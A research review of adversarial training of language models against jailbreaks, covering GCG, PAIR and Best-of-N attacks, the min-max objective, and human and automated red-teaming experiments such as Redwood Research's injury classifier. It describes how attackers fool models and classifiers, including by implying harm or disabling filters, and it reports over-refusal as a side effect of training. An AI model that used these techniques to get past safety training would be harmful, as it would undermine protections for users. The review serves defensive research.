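# Adversarial training of language models against harmful outputs: the published evidence and how to plan a new experiment

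## How adversarial training of a language model works

In adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails, then trains the model on them to make it more reliable. For large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the failures considered here are harmful outputs, such as working malware or a plan for defrauding someone. Developers already train their models to refuse requests for such things, but refusal depends on wording. A model may refuse a request but comply when a user puts it in the past tense or translates it into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) try to fix these two weaknesses in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Researchers call a prompt a jailbreak when it gets a safety-trained model to produce output it was trained to refuse.

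Current models still have this weakness. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a second language model to reword each of 7,826 harmful requests based on the target model's answers. This search obtained harmful output for 8.5% of the requests from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 5.0% from its Fable 5 and 8.8% from the newer Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as ciphers almost never worked on the two models tested with them, so the remaining failures are mostly ones that someone has to search for.

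### One round of training

A round of adversarial training starts with a list of harmful requests. An attacker, which may be a person, a program or another model, searches for versions of each request that make the model in training (the defender) comply. Three automated attacks recur in this literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which uses the model's gradients (the rates at which its output probabilities change with its input) to choose tokens to append to a prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target's answers. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, which tries many random variations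 of a prompt and keeps any that succeed.

Most attempts to elicit harmful outputs fail. A judge, usually another model, decides which outputs count as harmful, and only the inputs that produced them are kept. Judges make mistakes, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of models depends on how success is measured. For example, to train the small open model Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, evaluated about 228,000 attempts per round across 100 requests and kept at most 16 successful prompts for each pair of request and attack.

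The experimenter then pairs every surviving input with a desired answer. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used "Sorry, I can't do that" for every input. The weight update makes the desired answer more probable after the attacking prompt and the harmful answer less probable. The update also includes ordinary examples, called a retain set, to preserve the model's useful behaviour.

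Adversarial training needs a retain set of benign examples, because a model can otherwise meet the other two requirements by refusing everything. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran a single round on Llama-3-8B with and without benign examples. The model trained with them complied with 75.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while the model trained without them complied with none.

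After the update, the attacker searches again, because the old inputs work less well and others may now work. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repeating the search by training one set of models on attacks generated once, against the original model, and another on attacks generated anew during training. At least one test attack succeeded on 25% of requests for the Zephyr-7B model trained on the old attacks, compared with 12.5% for the one trained on new attacks. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 52.5% and 25%. The test had only 40 requests, so the Zephyr gap is five requests and could be partly due to chance in training and testing. The Llama gap is eleven requests, which is harder to attribute to chance.

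Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, needed 20 minutes to build one GCG prompt against a model with 7 billion weights. Their training method, R2D2, saves time by reusing a pool of 180 attack prompts. Before each weight update, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves each with five GCG steps and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight processors. Building eight new prompts for each update, 4,000 in all, would have taken one processor about 55 days, ten times as much computing as the whole training run.

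### The min-max objective

Searching and updating are two halves of one optimisation problem. In the notation of Akhondzadeh and colleagues it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\,[\,h(x,y)\,]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $x$ is a harmful request drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of prompts that the attacker can construct from $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is one of them. Given $\tilde{x}$, the model produces an answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$. The function $h(x,y)$ equals 1 if the answer gives real help with the original request and 0 if it does not. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the innermost term is the probability of a harmful answer. The maximization finds the prompt with the highest such probability,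 and researchers call this search the inner loop. The minimization, or outer loop, adjusts the weights to lower the average of those worst cases.

Training cannot easily minimise $h$ itself, which is a verdict on a finished text and has no gradient to follow. Most methods substitute a loss that they can compute from the model's probabilities. With $y^{+}$ for the desired answer and $y^{-}$ for the harmful one, it has the form

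$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid\tilde{x}) + \log \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid\tilde{x}) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $R$ is a penalty for changed behaviour on the retain set and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Xhonneux and colleagues used the ordinary training loss on everyday conversations for $R$. Hu and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. The substitution matters. A model can make one harmful answer very improbable and still have countless others available, so a low value of $\mathcal{L}$ does not guarantee a low value of the quantity that the experimenter cares about.

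A small invented example shows what the maximum does. Take three requests with two wordings each, and suppose the model gives a harmful answer with these probabilities:

| Request | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Training on the average would use all six prompts equally, and their mean is 0.35. Worst-case training uses wording 2 of A and wording 1 of B and C, whose mean is 0.53.

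Now suppose there are two possible weight updates. The first cuts wording 2 of B from 0.40 to zero, and the second cuts wording 2 of A from 0.90 to 0.60. Average training favors the first because it lowers the six-prompt average by 0.067, while the second lowers it by only 0.05. But the first update leaves the worst-case mean unchanged, because an attacker who is free to choose would use wording 1 of B, which still works half the time. The second update lowers the worst-case mean by 0.10.

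Suppose instead that a full round of worst-case training brings its three chosen prompts down to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged. Wording 2 of B, at 0.40, is then the worst prompt in the table, so the next search will select it.

The objective uses the worst wording of each request, then averages over requests. A model that always fails on one request in a hundred therefore gets the same score as a model that fails 1% of the time on every request, although for some harms the two models are very different.

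### From images to language

The method comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten digits by shifting every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raised a digit-recognition network's error. The network misclassified 89.4% of these adversarial images. They then trained a network on ordinary and adversarial images together, recomputing the alterations as the weights changed, and the error rate on adversarial images fell to 17.9%. Training with random pixel shifts of comparable size barely helped, leaving that error rate at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Few random shifts raise the network's error much, so it is worth searching for the ones that do.

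Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its min-max form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\,\max_{d\in S}\; \ell_\theta(x+d,\; c)\,\Big]$$

In this version, $x$ is an image, $c$ is its correct label, $\ell_\theta$ is the classification loss of a network with weights $\theta$, and $d$ is a change from a permitted set $S$, for instance all changes that alter no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. If even the largest loss over $S$ is small, no permitted change can fool the network. To check whether their search came near this maximum, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images. The losses it reached were close together, with no outliers. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 89% of digits but only 46% of the small colour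 photographs in CIFAR10.

Adversarial training is harder with text than with images for two reasons. First, pixel values can be changed slightly, but tokens are discrete, so gradients give only hints about which substitution to try. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ possible values. Second, an attack on a language model can find a damaging prompt, but without evidence comparable to what Mądry and colleagues had for images that no other permitted input would do more damage. Researchers can instead alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, because these vary smoothly. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that producing an adversarial example this way takes less than a hundredth as much computation as R2D2 does. But the altered embeddings usually correspond to no real token, so a model trained to resist them still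 has to be tested on typed prompts.

The aim also differs. An image classifier should give the same label after a small change, because the picture still shows the same thing. An attacker can give a language model any prompt, so Hu and colleagues treat prompts as triggers for harmful output whose meaning the attacker need not preserve. Mazeika and colleagues contrast making a network's responses smoother with restricting what it can output at all. The second task has no natural limit on the attack, such as a maximum change per pixel, and no single correct answer to train towards, so the experimenter has to choose both.

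### What an experimenter has to choose

A threat model sets limits on the attacker by stating what they can see, what they can change and how many attempts they can make. Franco assumed an outsider who sees only the text that the model returns, whereas GCG requires access to the model's weights. An attacker may be able to add a suffix, rewrite the whole prompt, or even write the opening words of the model's reply. The number of attempts is the most easily forgotten limit, but a claim that a model resists attack means little without it. When Hughes and colleagues put each harmful request once to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, they got harmful output for 0.6% of requests. With 100 random variations of each request, the share rose to 41%, and with 10,000 it reached 78%.

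Within those limits, the experimenter chooses the attacker that supplies the training examples and the requests the attacker will work on. Any finite list of requests omits most of the harmful prompts people could write, and the paper by Hu and colleagues takes its title from this gap.

The choice of desired answer may matter. Hu's group trained a model towards a prescribed refusal, and when Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 of its replies to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. Akhondzadeh's group trained their own model to imitate the varied replies that a copy of it gave to the unaltered request, and no reply made up more than 0.01% of the total. They then forced both models to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. Hu's model stopped refusing outright and mostly produced broken text, while theirs still refused in a substantial share of cases. The two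 models were also trained on different attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the desired answer.

Experimenters need to decide whether the retain set will include harmless requests that look harmful as well as everyday conversation. The requests in the final test, and some of the attacks, should be new to the model. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 of HarmBench's 510 harmful behaviours for testing and forbid developers to tune on them. They also found that R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts alone, helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

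### Measuring the result

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if attack $j$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. The rate for attack $j$ over $n$ requests is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ij}$. The any-attack success rate, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j a_{ij}$, is the share of requests for which at least one attack in a set succeeds. Papers also call it the "at least one" or "best-of-all" rate.

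The success rate of a single attack can be far below the any-attack rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. When Dékány and colleagues tested a model trained with R2D2 on 40 requests, GCG succeeded on none of them, an attack that paraphrases requests persuasively succeeded on 65%, and the any-attack rate was 77.5%. Adding an attack to the set can raise the any-attack rate but never lower it, so the rate is comparable only between models that faced the same set.

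The denominator of a reported success rate also needs checking. Franco divides by the number of attempts, and the fixed disguises were tested by presenting each request in six disguised forms. Opus 4.8 gave harmful output in 80 of those 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. If each success came from a different request, the rate per request would be 1.0%.

The main drawback of adversarial training is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues reduced the any-attack rate of the model Qwen2.5-14B from 100% to 14%, but its compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 84% to 31%. In one case, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed (78.9% to 78.2%), so testing only general knowledge would have missed the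 over-refusal.

### Neighbouring practices

Red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures, overlaps with adversarial training but can end with a report of the failures, without training the model on them. Franco collected 3,217 confirmed harmful outputs from the three Anthropic models and did not change any weights. The prompts that produced them could serve as the search half of a training round.

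Filters also leave the model's weights unchanged. They block suspicious prompts or answers, and Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining them with defences inside the model, partly because a jailbroken model can help a user encode its output so that a filter misses it. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional filter on Google's Gemini models before attacking them, reasoning that a malicious user would do the same. Switching filters off also helps when testing adversarial training, because otherwise an attack may fail only because the filter blocked it.

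## Experiments with human attackers

People can both write attacks and judge whether the results are harmful, so experimenters who had no reliable way to automate that judgment paid people to supply adversarial examples. Between 2019 and 2022, three groups used such examples to train classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as offensive and safe.

### Crowdworkers and an offensive-language classifier

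Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, began with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and let workers attack the new version. They ran three such rounds.

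The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the later rounds, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. The extra condition made little difference because fewer than 1% of messages got past the newest classifier but not the original.

Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and the researchers trained a second series of classifiers on those. They compared the two series by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a classifier misses offensive messages or flags harmless ones. On test messages from the three adversarial rounds, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 and the other scored 41.8. This comparison is biased towards adversarial training because the test messages came from the same rounds as its training messages. The falling scores of the workers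 who tried to beat the classifiers are better evidence, since those workers were free to try something new in each round.

Adversarial training also led to more false alarms on the original Wikipedia comments. Of the comments that the first classifier flagged, 85% were offensive. That share fell to 71% after three adversarial rounds, but only to 82% for the classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages. So most of the extra false alarms came with the adversarial examples and not simply with more training.

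Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average score went back up to 2.89 against the best classifier from the earlier rounds, which saw only the new message. Workers had found that a sentence that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply. The classifier had become harder to beat with single messages, but attackers recovered much of their success once they could make use of the earlier conversation.

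### Twenty rounds instead of three

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens over many rounds of attack and retraining. The model's task, which was unrelated to harm, was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Three groups of crowdworkers wrote sentences about the same ten paragraphs, 550 per round for 20 rounds. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, roughly once a day. Workers in the two adversarial groups earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model, if other workers agreed on the right answer.

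Experts wrote the sentences for the final test without any model to attack, so a model could not do well just by recognising how attackers write. The model trained against the regularly updated opponent got 84.4% right and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The model trained on attacks against the fixed model scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

After four rounds, however, the model trained on ordinary sentences was still the most accurate. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that adversarial data was worse. Adversarial data also cost about twice as much per example.

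On two existing test sets with different paragraphs, all three models did only about as well as the model the researchers had started from. The benefit did carry over to a newer model that Wallace and colleagues trained on the same three collections. It reached 83.1% when trained on ordinary sentences, 84.6% on attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% on attacks on the updated model.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

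Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, wanted much higher reliability than either of these groups. Its researchers had in mind future systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used story writing as a harmless stand-in. A language model reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any person or animal. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts, including illness and death, and so does revealing that an existing injury is worse than it seemed.

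The researchers trained a separate classifier with 304 million weights to filter the output of the story generator, a model with 2.7 billion weights that they left unchanged. The generator produces a sentence, and the classifier estimates the probability that it contains an injury. The filter then either accepts the sentence or has the generator produce another, up to 100 times. An adversarial example in this experiment is a text that contains an injury but that the classifier accepts.

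The first classifier, the baseline, learned from fan fiction that the generator had continued and people had labelled. The team then added adversarial examples from three sources, one after another:

| Source | Texts used for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with generated endings | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks that contractors wrote by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of those attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
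| Attacks that contractors wrote with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

For the handwritten attacks, contractors typed a story and its ending into a web page that showed the classifier's score, and could submit the text once the score dropped below 5%. The team then had GPT-3 paraphrase these attacks, kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and had people label them. This method produced the largest set because checking an example is much quicker than inventing one, but four out of five paraphrases contained no injury.

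The tool gave contractors an injurious text to start from and highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking a word brought up possible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Contractors were asked to pick replacements that fooled the classifier and kept the injury.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, found that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning, and patience. Simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed. The contractors succeeded by implying an injury without stating it, or by describing it in poetic language. Once they found a tactic that worked, they looked for variations on it.

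To make the comparison fair, Ziegler and colleagues trained every classifier on the same total number of texts, removing some fan fiction each time they added attacks. About one in nine texts in the final classifier's training set came from the three adversarial sources.

### Setting the threshold

The filter rejects a sentence when the classifier's estimate exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero would reject every sentence, whether or not it described an injury, so the team limited how much the filter could reduce the quality of the stories. Raters compared filtered with unfiltered story endings, and a 50% preference rate for the filtered endings would mean they liked both equally. For each classifier, the team chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%.

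The resulting thresholds lay between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filters would reject a sentence with an estimated 99.7% chance of being harmless. They rejected about a quarter of all harmless endings, but raters hardly noticed, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that he would expect a larger loss in quality on tasks with fewer good answers. Refusing a quarter of harmless questions would be impractical for a model that has to answer them.

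The strict threshold explains most of the system's reliability on ordinary stories. The team collected 100,033 new texts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, missed two of those 2,447. The classifier with handwritten attacks added to its training missed three, and the other two classifiers missed two each. These counts are too small to rank the four classifiers.

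Ziegler and colleagues also estimated how often the filtered system would let an injury through. They gave more weight to stories that lead the generator to propose one injury after another, because these give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. The estimated rate was 0.003% with the baseline classifier and 0.002% with the final one, compared with 2.4% for the generator alone. Filtering cut the injury rate roughly a thousandfold, but the intervals for the two classifiers overlap almost completely, so adversarial training made no measurable difference to this rate.

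### Minutes per failure

Adversarial training did make a difference when people set out to beat the classifier. The team measured it by the working time that contractors needed to find one failure. Each day it assigned every contractor to one of the classifiers at random, without revealing which. It then divided the total time spent on a classifier by the number of successful attacks, after other contractors had checked that the texts really contained injuries. Contractors now had to get below the filter's real threshold and not just below 5%. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool:

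| | Baseline classifier | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

Time to failure is useful when failures are too rare to find by sampling. The team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier among random stories would require labelling about 30,000 stories and cost around $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one for about $8.

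The improvement was modest. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would find about 18 successful attacks instead of about 37. One commenter had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Raising the time per attack from 13 minutes to a working year of about 1,800 hours would take 13 doublings. A member of the team agreed that much remained to be done, and said that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence.

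The doubling doesn't show how the final classifier would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack, because that classifier had already trained on both kinds in the table, those written by hand and those written with the tool. Measuring in minutes also counts all failures equally, although the contractors' successes were often borderline. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found somewhat milder injuries in those that fooled the adversarially trained classifiers. The worst of the ten against the baseline mentioned a lost hand, while the worst against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

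The final classifier caught most of the attacks that contractors had designed for earlier versions, while attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of its remaining weaknesses were therefore already present in earlier versions rather than introduced by training.

### The authors' reassessment

In September 2022, Redwood Research said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its original announcement had been too positive. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer.

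A member of the team, whose habits differed from the contractors', also found a glaring failure using the tool. In about 40 minutes, the researcher wrote a text in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a string of unrelated phrases. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%. The paper's appendix has a close variant of this text that took about an hour. Contractors had needed an average of 26 minutes to find much weaker failures, so their results gave a misleading picture of what the classifier would let through.

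In another follow-up, the team replaced the strict threshold with a 50% one, so that the classifier rejected only texts it rated more likely than not to contain an injury. At that threshold, it classified as harmless more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-written attacks, a kind it had been trained on. Yet most attacks of this kind were injurious (79% of those used for training by the reassessment's count, or 62% by the paper's). Redwood Research attributes the result to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team had already tried showing the model these examples several times more often, with almost no effect.

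Checking whether the model has learned the adversarial examples it was trained on takes little effort and is worth doing early in any repeat of the experiment. If the model has not learned them, its failure on new attacks is weak evidence about whether such learning would generalise.

### Learning to recognise the attack

Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier "recognizing telltale signs" of the attack data. Text edited word by word to lower a classifier's score tends to read oddly, and the classifier can learn to raise its score slightly whenever the wording is odd. With a threshold near 0.2%, a slight rise is enough to block many attacks, so contractors will need longer to find one that works. But the classifier will be no better at spotting injuries in text written in other ways.

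The scores are consistent with the classifier having learned to recognise the tool's style. On held-out attacks of the kinds it had trained on, the final classifier rarely let an injurious text past the strict threshold, but it almost never rated one as more likely than not to be injurious. A small model that had learned something about injuries but remained unsure could produce the same scores. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by testing the classifier on the harmless texts that contractors produced with the same tool. A classifier that has learned about injuries should accept most of these, while one that has learned the tool's style will reject them about as often as the injurious ones.

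Dinan and colleagues' data allowed a similar shortcut. Their workers wrote only offensive messages, and all the harmless messages came from a separate collection of small talk between strangers, so a classifier could raise its test score partly by learning which collection a message came from. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on sentences written without a model in view, and part of the benefit remained. The same problem could arise with automated attacks, and may partly explain why R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

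### Three proposed remedies

The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they drifted towards texts in which the injury was barely present. Redwood Research concluded that it should have rewarded severity and built tools to help with that. The function $h$ in the min-max objective has only two values, so a hint of an old wound counts as much as a violent death. Rewarding severity amounts to giving $h$ more values.

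Ziegler told Filan that the project defined injury so broadly that the classifier's hardest cases were ones people might disagree about. A miscommunication made this problem worse by removing the "unsure" option from the test data, so labellers had to call many doubtful texts injurious. He would now define the catastrophe narrowly for the final test and use a wider definition in training, to leave a safety margin. Borderline examples are still useful under this plan, but they cannot replace glaring ones.

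**A new experiment could update the model more often.** The team retrained the classifier only once while contractors were attacking it with the tool. Ziegler thought they had relied on a handful of strategies, and they had little reason to look for others while the old ones worked. With frequent updates, attacks that the classifier could recognise by their style would soon stop working, so contractors would have to write more natural texts and the classifier would have to learn to recognise the injuries themselves.

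This remedy has the most evidence. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks on a regularly updated model were better training data than attacks on a fixed one, although the advantage shrank to 1.2 percentage points when they trained the newer model. In 2025 Dékány and colleagues found a similar advantage for fresh attacks when the attacker was automated. Neither experiment tested Redwood's further claim that attackers run out of recognisable tricks and the model becomes robust in general. Dinan and colleagues' last round gives reason to doubt that claim, because three updates had made single-message attacks much less effective but did not prepare the classifier for replies in a conversation.

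Frequent updates are practical with human attackers, since Wallace and colleagues completed a round in about 24 hours. Automated attackers would be faster, and Redwood Research tried to train one. The team had no automatic way to judge whether a text involved an injury, so it rewarded a language model for producing texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The model often produced harmless texts that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its output lacked variety.

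**A task is more informative if failing it takes competence.** The injury classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about stopping a model from doing something it can do. Redwood Research proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the story generator itself. A weak generator would then almost never fail, and one that did fail would have to know how to describe an injury. The team hoped that such a model could also learn to avoid describing one.

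A reader of the reassessment gave GPT-3 the text with the exploding eyes. The model did not answer correctly when asked directly whether the text contained violence, but it found the injury when told to go through the text step by step. This supports the view that the classifier originally missed the injury because it did not understand the text. A team member replied that the text came from a search for inputs that would fool that particular classifier, so a different model could be expected to handle it. Attacking GPT-3 with the same tool would be more informative.

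Later work on jailbreaks has made this change of task, though for other reasons. Researchers now train the model that writes the answer, and a model needs some skill to write working malware. R2D2 trains a chat model in this way, but attacks other than GCG still often succeeded against that model, so the change has not been enough by itself. These experiments do avoid the confusion in Redwood's project, because a model that gives a harmful answer has shown that it is capable of giving one.

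### Disagreement about the result

Redwood Research thought its own choices could explain the failure, so it did not believe it had demonstrated a negative result. It had used a small model and few adversarial examples, defined injury broadly, and waited too long between classifier updates. The team took the project as evidence that people who make many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness, and as weak evidence about what better execution could achieve.

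That is a fair reading of the data, but it means that almost no outcome of this experiment could have counted against adversarial training, which is a fault in the design. Before the experiment, the team could have checked whether the model could learn the adversarial examples and decided how many rounds without improvement would count as failure.

Another commenter thought the threshold was part of the problem. The task penalized false alarms so little that the baseline could reach a very low failure rate by rejecting a great deal, which left hardly any room to measure an improvement. A task in which both kinds of error matter would produce more errors to compare. The team agreed that such a task might have been a better choice, but pointed out that the classifiers also performed similarly on ordinary stories at less strict thresholds. A different threshold would therefore probably not have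 revealed a benefit on ordinary stories.

Critics in 2023 found the outcome unsurprising. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers against changes too small for a person to notice, with limited success, and Redwood had let its attackers write anything. The critics thought that studying earlier work more closely could have saved time or suggested a new approach. Others thought earlier projects with human-written attacks on text were a better comparison. The classifier did fairly well by that standard. A member of the team reported beating a sentiment classifier from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but needing the tool to beat Redwood's.

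An adviser to Redwood's later work objected that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. He thought the team's mistake was tackling two hard problems at once, unrestricted attacks and a kind of harm that only people could judge. After the paper, the team kept the unrestricted attacks but moved to simpler tasks that a program could check. It wanted to learn, among other things, whether training on the worst failures is necessary and how often a model needs updating. According to the adviser, the researchers made less progress than they wanted over several months and then stopped.

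## Experiments with automatically found attack prompts

Contractors wrote about 6,400 of the attacks in Redwood Research's experiment. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, published the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. A second copy of Gopher wrote 500,000 questions for the chatbot, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive answers.

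The simplest method was to have Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. These questions drew 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then tried to raise that rate by showing Gopher examples of questions that had worked, by fine-tuning it on them, and by using reinforcement learning to reward questions that drew offensive answers. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". A stronger penalty for departing from Gopher's usual wording produced questions about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

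Perez and colleagues did not train the chatbot on the failures they found. Their method could supply prompts for adversarial training, but the "invisible" questions show a risk of using it that way. An attacker rewarded only for success can end up repeating one kind of attack, and a model trained on its prompts may learn to resist little else.

### The cost of searching over tokens

GCG needs far more computation per prompt. At each step it calculates a gradient, uses it to propose single-token changes, and runs the model on many candidate prompts to find the best one. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original attack used 513,000 model evaluations over two models and 500 steps. That is 513 evaluations per model at each step, which fits one gradient calculation and 512 candidates. By comparison,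 adversarial training on images needs fewer than ten gradient steps per weight update.

Faster hardware has shortened GCG attacks only a little. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 1.3 seconds per GCG step against Llama 3 on an H100 processor. At that speed, 500 steps take about 11 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes per prompt that Mazeika and colleagues needed on an older chip.

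Attack strings found on one model often fail on another. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. GCG strings built against the small model Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 30% of the time on two much larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that experimenters should run a new search on the model they are training, or at least a close relative, rather than reuse strings from another model.

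Jain and colleagues avoided the search by using attacks written by people, taken from the 38,961 that Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, to follow instructions, drawing one example in five from this collection and pairing it with a refusal. GCG succeeded on 96% of harmful requests both with and without this training. When they instead used the attacks to train a model that was already fine-tuned, the rate was 95%.

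This result is weak evidence about whether training on one kind of attack protects against another. Even without an attack, the trained models complied with 94% and 89% of the harmful requests. They had barely learned to refuse, so they had little resistance that could have carried over to GCG.

The researchers also tried lowering the probability of the harmful answers directly. The model then repeated the same word or token in reply to almost every prompt, even when the researchers cut attacks to one example in twenty.

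### R2D2's losses and results

Mazeika and colleagues put the token search back into the training loop with R2D2, which reuses a pool of attack prompts. Each prompt $x_i$ in the pool comes with a target string $t_i$, the text that GCG is trying to make the model produce. After the GCG steps, the update uses two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

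Here $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ produces the string $t$ after the prompt $x$. The first loss makes the target string less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which consists of conversations from the UltraChat dataset.

An away loss of $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target string, corresponds to what Jain and colleagues tried. It has no lower limit, and reducing $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.1. With $-\log(1-p)$, the reduction from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by only 0.009, so there is little pressure to reduce $p$ further once the target string is rare. This may be one reason why R2D2 produced a usable model.

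Mazeika's group trained Mistral-7B with R2D2. GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, the next most resistant models. Every other attack also worked less well than on Zephyr-7B, which started from the same base model but was not trained with R2D2. The improvement was smaller for PAIR, for a similar method called TAP, and for the example-based method from Perez and colleagues. Averaged over all attacks, the R2D2 model was less resistant than both Llama 2 models.

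A possible explanation is that the away loss penalises only one target string per prompt, so the penalty does not apply when an attack gets the model to comply in different words.

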